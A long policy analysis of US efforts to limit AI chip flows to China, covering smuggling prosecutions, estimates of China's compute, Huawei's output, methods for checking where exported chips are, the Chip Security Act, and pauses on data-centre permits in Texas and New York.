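The larger case became public in March 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send American-assembled servers to China. Authorities arrested two of them, and the third was a fugitive. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the defendants included a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and that the case involved at least $2.5 billion of technology. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

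The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary company, and they may not all have reached China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors give an explicit figure only for the $510 million of servers that arrived there in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the intermediary's orders went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

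In the much smaller case from November 2025, prosecutors charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals. According to the Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the four exported Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023 to November 2025. MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025) reports that they allegedly received $3.9 million from China. Epoch AI puts the quantity at 400 older A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s. The Super Micro servers held more than a thousand times as much computing power, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the volume of smuggling.

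The second large allegation concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, founded in 2023. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia took its own inventory of Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most were from the newer Blackwell generation. This gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

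The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The timeline lists no charges, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out.

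On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods under US export controls. It also added six Megaspeed-linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The department will review applications to supply them with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

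The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after the inspection. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its customer. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry. The department had made no other additions to the list since October 2025. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed limited the damage in the meantime, but it didn't bind other suppliers of controlled goods the way an Entity List entry does.

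The two departments defend their record by citing 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export-control cases. These figures measure enforcement activity but not how many smugglers the authorities miss, which is also the largest unknown in Epoch AI's estimate.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay insiders to report chip smuggling that investigators cannot see. Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced it with Democratic senator Mark Warner. The Senate has passed the bill, which at that point still needed a House vote. Under the terms described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower whose original information led to successful enforcement could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting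 platform and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for reporting.

The bill would probably work best inside American companies such as server makers and distributors, because the government can collect fines from them. An employee of a small reseller in Southeast Asia might know just as much, but the United States may never collect a fine from that reseller, and American employment law would do little to protect the employee from being fired.

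### How much computing power China has

Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Smuggling has substantially increased China's compute but has had little effect on the global balance. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, so about a third of China's compute was smuggled. Worldwide sales up to then were 20.2 million, which gives China a 9% share. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute, but China would still have only about 14% of the world total.

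Even through legal sales, China got much less computing power for its money than it could have bought without controls. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and received the equivalent of 220,000 H100s. At the prices in the largest smuggling cases, the same money would have bought unrestricted chips equivalent to roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million H100s, if Nvidia had been able to supply them. This comparison understates the H20's value for inference, which was its strength.

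Most of the AI chips China makes are Huawei Ascends. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips. The latest Ascend has only about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is no more than 6%.

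Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI divides the 2026 output by the memory each chip uses:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also identifies memory as the coming bottleneck. But SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to devote 30,000 silicon wafers a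 month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by 2028.

Part of Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign components that got past the controls. Its best chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company. Output figures for 2025 therefore exaggerate what China's factories could make on their own.

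Huawei now relies more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, and much depends on SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work. There are no reliable public measurements, so analysts have to assume a figure. A simple model treats defects as scattered evenly over the wafer:

yield = e^(-defects per square millimetre x area in square millimetres)

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work. Each is 137 square millimetres, so the formula gives about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 18% of 665-square-millimetre processors would work, and 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. Huawei shrank its processors by roughly this much between its 2025 and 2026 chips. A wafer also holds more of the smaller processors, so SMIC would get over three times as many working ones from each wafer. Each smaller processor would do less computing, which is one reason the new Ascend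 is so far behind Nvidia's chips.

### The lag between Chinese and American models

Most of the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China, so the gap between them and the best closed American models is a common measure of how far China lags. Epoch AI estimates this gap at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The measure is imperfect because companies in both countries have unreleased models.

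This is much less than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute grows at that rate and the two countries' shares stay constant, the time China needs to reach the present American level follows from the ratio of 72 to 10:

ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) = about 2.2 years.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly equates a tenfold lead in compute with a lead of one to two years. On either figure, Chinese developers have made up most of the lag that their country's hardware would imply.

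One explanation is that American compute is spread over several competing companies and many other uses. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. The group expects China to lag by three to six months and argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. DeepSeek's small share shows that China had not done so.

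Chinese developers also use chips outside China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Renting chips abroad in this way was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. Estimates of smuggled chips exclude this computing power, and national hardware counts assign it to the country where the data centre is.

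Finally, a developer that is behind can skip much of the leader's work by reading published research and by training its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Distillation takes far less compute than reaching the same performance independently, and it requires access to the American model rather than to American chips. Alexander likewise argues that advances in one country soon spread to the other.

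A short lag therefore does not prove that the chip controls failed. Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the shortage hurts them. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The controls may also limit how many people can use Chinese models more than they limit how good the best one is. A developer can concentrate its chips on one training run, but every additional customer needs more inference. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices and free models probably explain some of the difference.

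China's lag behind the United States does not prove that the controls worked, because American companies would probably have led without them. American companies spent about four times as much on AI chips in 2025 as Chinese companies did, according to public reports cited by the AI Futures Project. Some of that difference exists because the controls kept Chinese companies from buying the chips they wanted, but nobody knows how much. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases of American chips, so US controls are not always the cause of a chip shortage in China.

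While the United States blocked sales of the H20, from April to July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Some demand evidently moved to the black market, where buyers could also get Blackwell chips. Smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls raised the cost of compute even for buyers who evaded them.

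### Do the controls make China self-sufficient?

Nvidia's argument that controls help Huawei depends partly on software. Engineers who have to work with Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in CANN, the software for programming them, and Huawei can then fix those faults. Better software attracts more developers to the chips. Epoch AI takes this feedback loop seriously because Nvidia's own software improved in much the same way, but it thinks CANN is still years behind.

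Demand for Huawei's Ascend chips is rising. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It bases this partly on Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue, which it says rose from $340 million to $4.73 billion in nine quarters. The last quarter's figure is nearly two-thirds of the Financial Times figure for all of 2025, so the two figures may cover different products, or one of them may be wrong.

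Revenue is in any case a poor measure of independence, because extra orders do not produce extra chips while memory is scarce. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes this argument using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The computing power Huawei produces would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's output grows.

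Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the assumption that was twice the highest public estimate at the time. Sceptics had therefore underestimated Huawei's production. Their conclusion has held so far because the gap in computing power is so wide that even doubling output hardly changes it.

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to China. If most were H200s, they would have given China about as much compute as Huawei's entire production for the year. Refusing such sales would immediately deprive China of that compute. Huawei would have to double its output to make up for it, which the memory shortage prevents for now.

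The self-sufficiency argument is stronger over a longer period. Scarcity makes Chinese memory more valuable and encourages CXMT and others to expand. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than ten times its output in 2026. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but enough for many training runs of the size common today. Huawei also plans to stack processors to make up for SMIC's older manufacturing process, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding them. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

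It is hard to say how much of China's effort to make its own chips was caused by American policy. The Chinese government set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the first controls on AI chips. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Individual Chinese companies have been less committed to domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, whenever they can get them.

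## Checking where exported chips are

An export licence names a chip's destination but doesn't ensure that the chip stays there. Regulators can later have the chip verify its approximate location over the internet, send someone to read serial numbers, or rely on the owner to report where it is. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that negotiators accepted for the annual defence bill in December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad.

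### Measuring distance with a signal

The electronic check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the case for adding such a check to AI chips. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key, different in each chip. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old answer. The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

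distance ≤ signal speed x round-trip time / 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a chip's reply arrives 10 ms after a message is sent to it, the chip is at most 200 x 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip and network equipment take some of that time to process the signal. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, so a regulator who wants a limit that holds whatever equipment is used has to use that speed, which gives 1,500 km.

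With a landmark server in Singapore, either figure rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. The reply does not show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, let alone which building it is in. Sites near the Chinese border are harder to check. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a server there would need to receive the reply within about a millisecond to rule out China.

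The test can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip has been moved, since it may be in China or nearby on a congested line. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also point out that a chip can reply only once it is installed and online, so the method misses diversion during shipping and storage. A smuggled chip would most likely not reply at all. A regulator therefore needs a list of the chips that should be replying and a rule for how long a chip can go without replying before someone investigates.

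Using several landmark servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement that uses past measurements from each server to calculate the chip's most probable position. This estimate is more precise but no longer guaranteed, because it assumes the connection behaves as it did before. Satellite navigation would be more precise still, but ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake. Newer services that authenticate their signals, such as one from Europe's Galileo system, may offer better protection.

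### What happens if the key gets out

If somebody copies a chip's key, another machine at the approved site can answer location checks in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by people who physically hold the chip, as a smuggler does. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would probably have to repeat the work for every chip, which would hinder someone moving thousands of chips more than a laboratory that wants a few dozen. Stronger physical protection for the key would make the results much more trustworthy, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), but chips already sold do not have it.

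Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without the key. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. Because no two chips come out of the factory exactly alike, the order in which the parts reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server sends a new starting number each time, which changes the race, so old answers can't be reused. In a test on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, the program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always matched.

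The test was very small for a method that would have to tell millions of chips apart, but timing is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. A chip could therefore be in another country without the extra delay being noticeable. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time must be consistent and that nobody must be able to speed up the calculation, but they have not yet established either.

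Checks based on the existing key cost little compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price per chip that xAI paid for Colossus, $12.5 million would buy only about 360 accelerators. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so a new network may not be necessary. Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be in place in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to four years and describes the method's precision as relatively low.

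### Counting chips in the racks

Avellar and Grunewald compare signal delay with more traditional checks:

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Return of selected chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing of export documents | Low | Not invasive |

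The ratings are judgements, and "high" is generous for signal delay because so much depends on the key. The advantage of an inspection is that a person can open a server and see whether it works. Inspections are slow and expensive, but inspectors do not have to look at every chip.

Suppose that 1% of the chips delivered to a large data centre have gone missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see each chip. Any one pick has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that 300 picks are all there is 0.99^300, or about 5%:

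chance of finding a gap = 1 - (1 - missing share)^(chips checked) = 1 - 0.99^300 = 95%

A sample of 300 works about as well for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with 20,000. Small losses take many more checks to detect than large ones. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks find a gap only 26% of the time, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to reach the same 95% detection rate. Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 of the 136,000 processors Megaspeed had imported, and at that rate ten random checks would have found a gap 99% of the time.

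This arithmetic requires a good list of chips to sample from. An inspector who samples from the racks instead of the delivery records will never find a missing chip. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show what a customer has received over the years, not what it holds now. Only companies in a BIS programme for trusted data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

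Chips also disappear from inventories for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. After two years, an honest operator with the same failure rate would have replaced nearly 1% of its original chips, and a check of 300 of them would find at least one missing 93% of the time. The inspector therefore also needs repair records, and has to treat a missing chip as a reason to ask questions, not proof of smuggling.

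Advance notice undermines the calculation, because an inspection can only detect chips that are missing on the day of the visit. An operator who knows the date can fill the gaps or remove whatever should not be there. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for inspection by putting out non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, complete with the maker's labels and serial numbers. They also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials against a list submitted earlier, look for tampered labels and make sure that the equipment runs. The strongest form of inspection combines physical and electronic checks. The inspector has a sample of chips switched on, and each must sign a cryptographic challenge.

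Surprise inspections abroad are difficult to arrange because American officials usually need the host government's cooperation. BIS also has few staff relative to the number of chips in circulation. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor can also direct a tour by live video, asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This costs less than a visit, but it is becoming less reliable as generated video improves.

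A cheaper alternative to surprise inspections is to have owners send in chips for checking. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate by an established courier. A chip smuggled into China would be hard to bring back in time. The sampling calculation is the same as for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. The embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips, and BIS would need a central register of chips, which it does not have.

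The least demanding check is a statement by the company that holds the chips. Its value depends on who makes it. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia knows what is there and risks a fine if it lies. A small foreign reseller may know nothing about the chips after the sale and is harder to fine.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster among the original sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga proposed adding another version, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House's defence bill.

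The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly. The term covers location checks based on signal delay, and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site. Periodic company statements count only if a company based in the United States, or its subsidiary, continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Commerce Department can accept any other method that it thinks gives significant confidence that a chip has not reached a prohibited country.

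The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and may set different ones for different regions and companies. It could demand signal checks from new cloud companies in Southeast Asia and accept a signed statement from Microsoft. It could also accept audits and statements everywhere, in which case the law would require no electronic tracking. ZDNet Korea (2026) described the committee's version as light regulation that recognises existing business practices.

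Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the original bill and found that most of the deadlines had doubled. The June amendment kept the longer deadlines and loosened some of the wording:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year, as far as practicable | Within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
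| Rule on reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, but optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

Under the June version, Commerce would report its recommendations to Congress after 210 days and propose rules after 270. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the report would come in July 2027, the proposed rules in September and the final rule in December. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if Commerce required them at all. The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay where they are.

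Commerce can waive the requirements only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and finding that several conditions are all met. The mechanisms must place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security. Foreign chips outside the rules must also be plentiful enough to cause problems that Commerce's other export powers have not solved. These conditions are strict, but Commerce would decide whether they are met, even though it is the department seeking the waiver. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

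The June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require hardware changes, or features that could switch a chip off or confine it to an area. It covers only data-centre chips outside the United States. Industry could get easier exports in return for cooperating, because Commerce must consider recommending more flexible rules for chips that have a mechanism. The original bill gave the same incentive and mentioned the prospect of larger and faster shipments to more countries.

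Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Commerce could require both in its rules, since the word "periodic" does not rule them out. A more serious weakness is that the amendment allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and current user of every covered chip. Without that record, inspectors have no reliable list to sample from, and nobody knows which chips to look for when some are not reporting.

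Congress may already have changed some of these details. On 4 December, before the final text appeared, Eastland reported that the three chip bills had changed very little in negotiations. She described a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of mechanisms in the June version.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise when he discussed the technical questions with them. According to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), their reaction was "yeah, of course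 we can do this".

Foster sponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. His account is still plausible, because researchers had already demonstrated a basic signal check on H100s and Nvidia was developing its own. The association may have meant a harder task that nobody has tested, such as tracking every company's chips reliably against determined smugglers. But its objection applies only to electronic tracking. Companies have carried out inventories and signed statements for decades, and the bill would let Commerce accept either.

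Nvidia announced its product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data on the chips' condition and location to a service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200 and with the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only the later two provide signed proof that a chip is genuine. The software cannot disable a chip. When the software was new, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

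Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that by early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use it to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's appearance at the Senate hearing, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. They will have to use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery.

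Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on its customers weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, since the company would be unlikely to do this if tracking could not work. The decision does not yet show that tracking stops smuggling. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Nvidia has not announced a start date, a method for locating chips during audits, or penalties for customers who refuse.

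The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds and has no effect on chips that disappear before anyone installs them. Nvidia can relax it at any time. A Commerce rule under the Chip Security Act would also cover AMD's chips, and violators would face export-law penalties.

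## Permission to build: sites, grid connections and moratoria

Export rules and location checks apply to chips that leave the United States. But nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is inside the country, where a developer with enough money mainly needs a site that can power its chips. The 145-day example run needs about 150 MW, and building a site of that size requires permission from several public bodies, any of which could refuse or attach conditions.

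### The approvals a large site needs

The first step is usually land-use approval, in which a city or county decides under its zoning rules whether a data centre can be built on a given plot. It can also limit the building's size or noise. Approval tends to take months, and longer if residents object. The local utility and the regional grid operator study whether power stations and lines can handle the extra load. New lines and substations can take several years to build, so the grid connection is often the slowest step.

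A developer that wants to generate electricity on site needs an air permit, usually from the state's environmental agency. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the agency has a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. Water comes from a local utility, or from the developer's own wells, which may need a state permit.

The grid connection is probably the best place to attach a condition on AI safety or security, because the utility and its customer deal with each other for as long as the site runs. In November 2026, Texas regulators proposed a standard contract for large customers. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities, disclose their water and energy use, and accept audits by the grid operator and the state. A government could also require customers to report the number of chips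 on site or meet a security standard. It would probably need new legislation, since utility regulators oversee prices and reliability and have little expertise in AI.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land to AI companies. The companies would have had to meet security standards and assess the national-security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

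### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The most sweeping proposal is the U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders, an independent, introduced in the Senate in March. Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. From the day it became law, the act would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under way.

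A site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also counts if it has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. This second test separates AI sites from most others fairly well, because ordinary racks usually draw less than 20 kilowatts and AI racks far more, though it would also cover the largest scientific supercomputers. Existing sites could keep running, but their owners might not be able to install newer chips, because the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks.

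The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, and include policies that prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

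Nobody knows how to guarantee some of these things, especially the prevention of job displacement, so the freeze could last for many years unless Congress repealed it. Only the product review directly addresses model safety, and it applies at release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without any review.

The export clause is even broader. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without comparable laws. No country, including the United States, has such laws, so the ban would initially cover the whole world. Britain and Japan would be treated more strictly than China is under the current licensing policy. The clause has no performance threshold. It also covers transfers within a foreign country, so a company in Malaysia could not pass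 its American chips to another data centre there.

The bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and would give it powers of subpoena and inspection. The reports would cover eleven subjects, including water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. They would not have to include how many chips a site holds or what it uses them for, although a regulator interested in frontier models would need this information and inspectors could easily obtain it.

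The bill's sponsors nevertheless present it as a way to slow AI itself. The announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), speaks of giving "democracy a chance to catch up". The bill's findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

In March, Daly (2026) judged in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

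### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The same day ERCOT, which runs that grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large applicants. Applicants must disclose their owners, subsidies, expected power and water use, and plans for limiting noise and traffic. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order treats AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency sites alike.

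Texas had good reason to check its queue of grid connection requests. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, with a combined requested load of 474 gigawatts (GW). Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. Developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, and the chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never arrive.

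Applying is also cheap by industry standards. Most applicants had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $7.5 million for a 150 MW site, or about 0.2% of what 100,000 accelerators and their share of the other equipment would cost at Colossus prices. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from the study.

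Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed permitting on 16 November, after ERCOT finished collecting information on community impacts. The grid pause was apparently still in force on 28 November. ERCOT must submit two reports to the commission by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the commission to ask for more authority over data centres when the legislature meets in January 2027.

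The grid pause has large gaps. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three: sites under construction that ERCOT had already approved, sites that generate their own power and need no grid connection, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. The pause on environmental permits could cover some of these, since gas turbines need an air permit regardless of location, but it lasted only eight weeks.

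### New York and the local votes

New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had rejected the idea in May. Her executive order pauses the state's review of incomplete permit applications for new or expanded data centres of 50 MW or more (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). The pause lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on power, water, air and noise. Projects that already have permits can go ahead.

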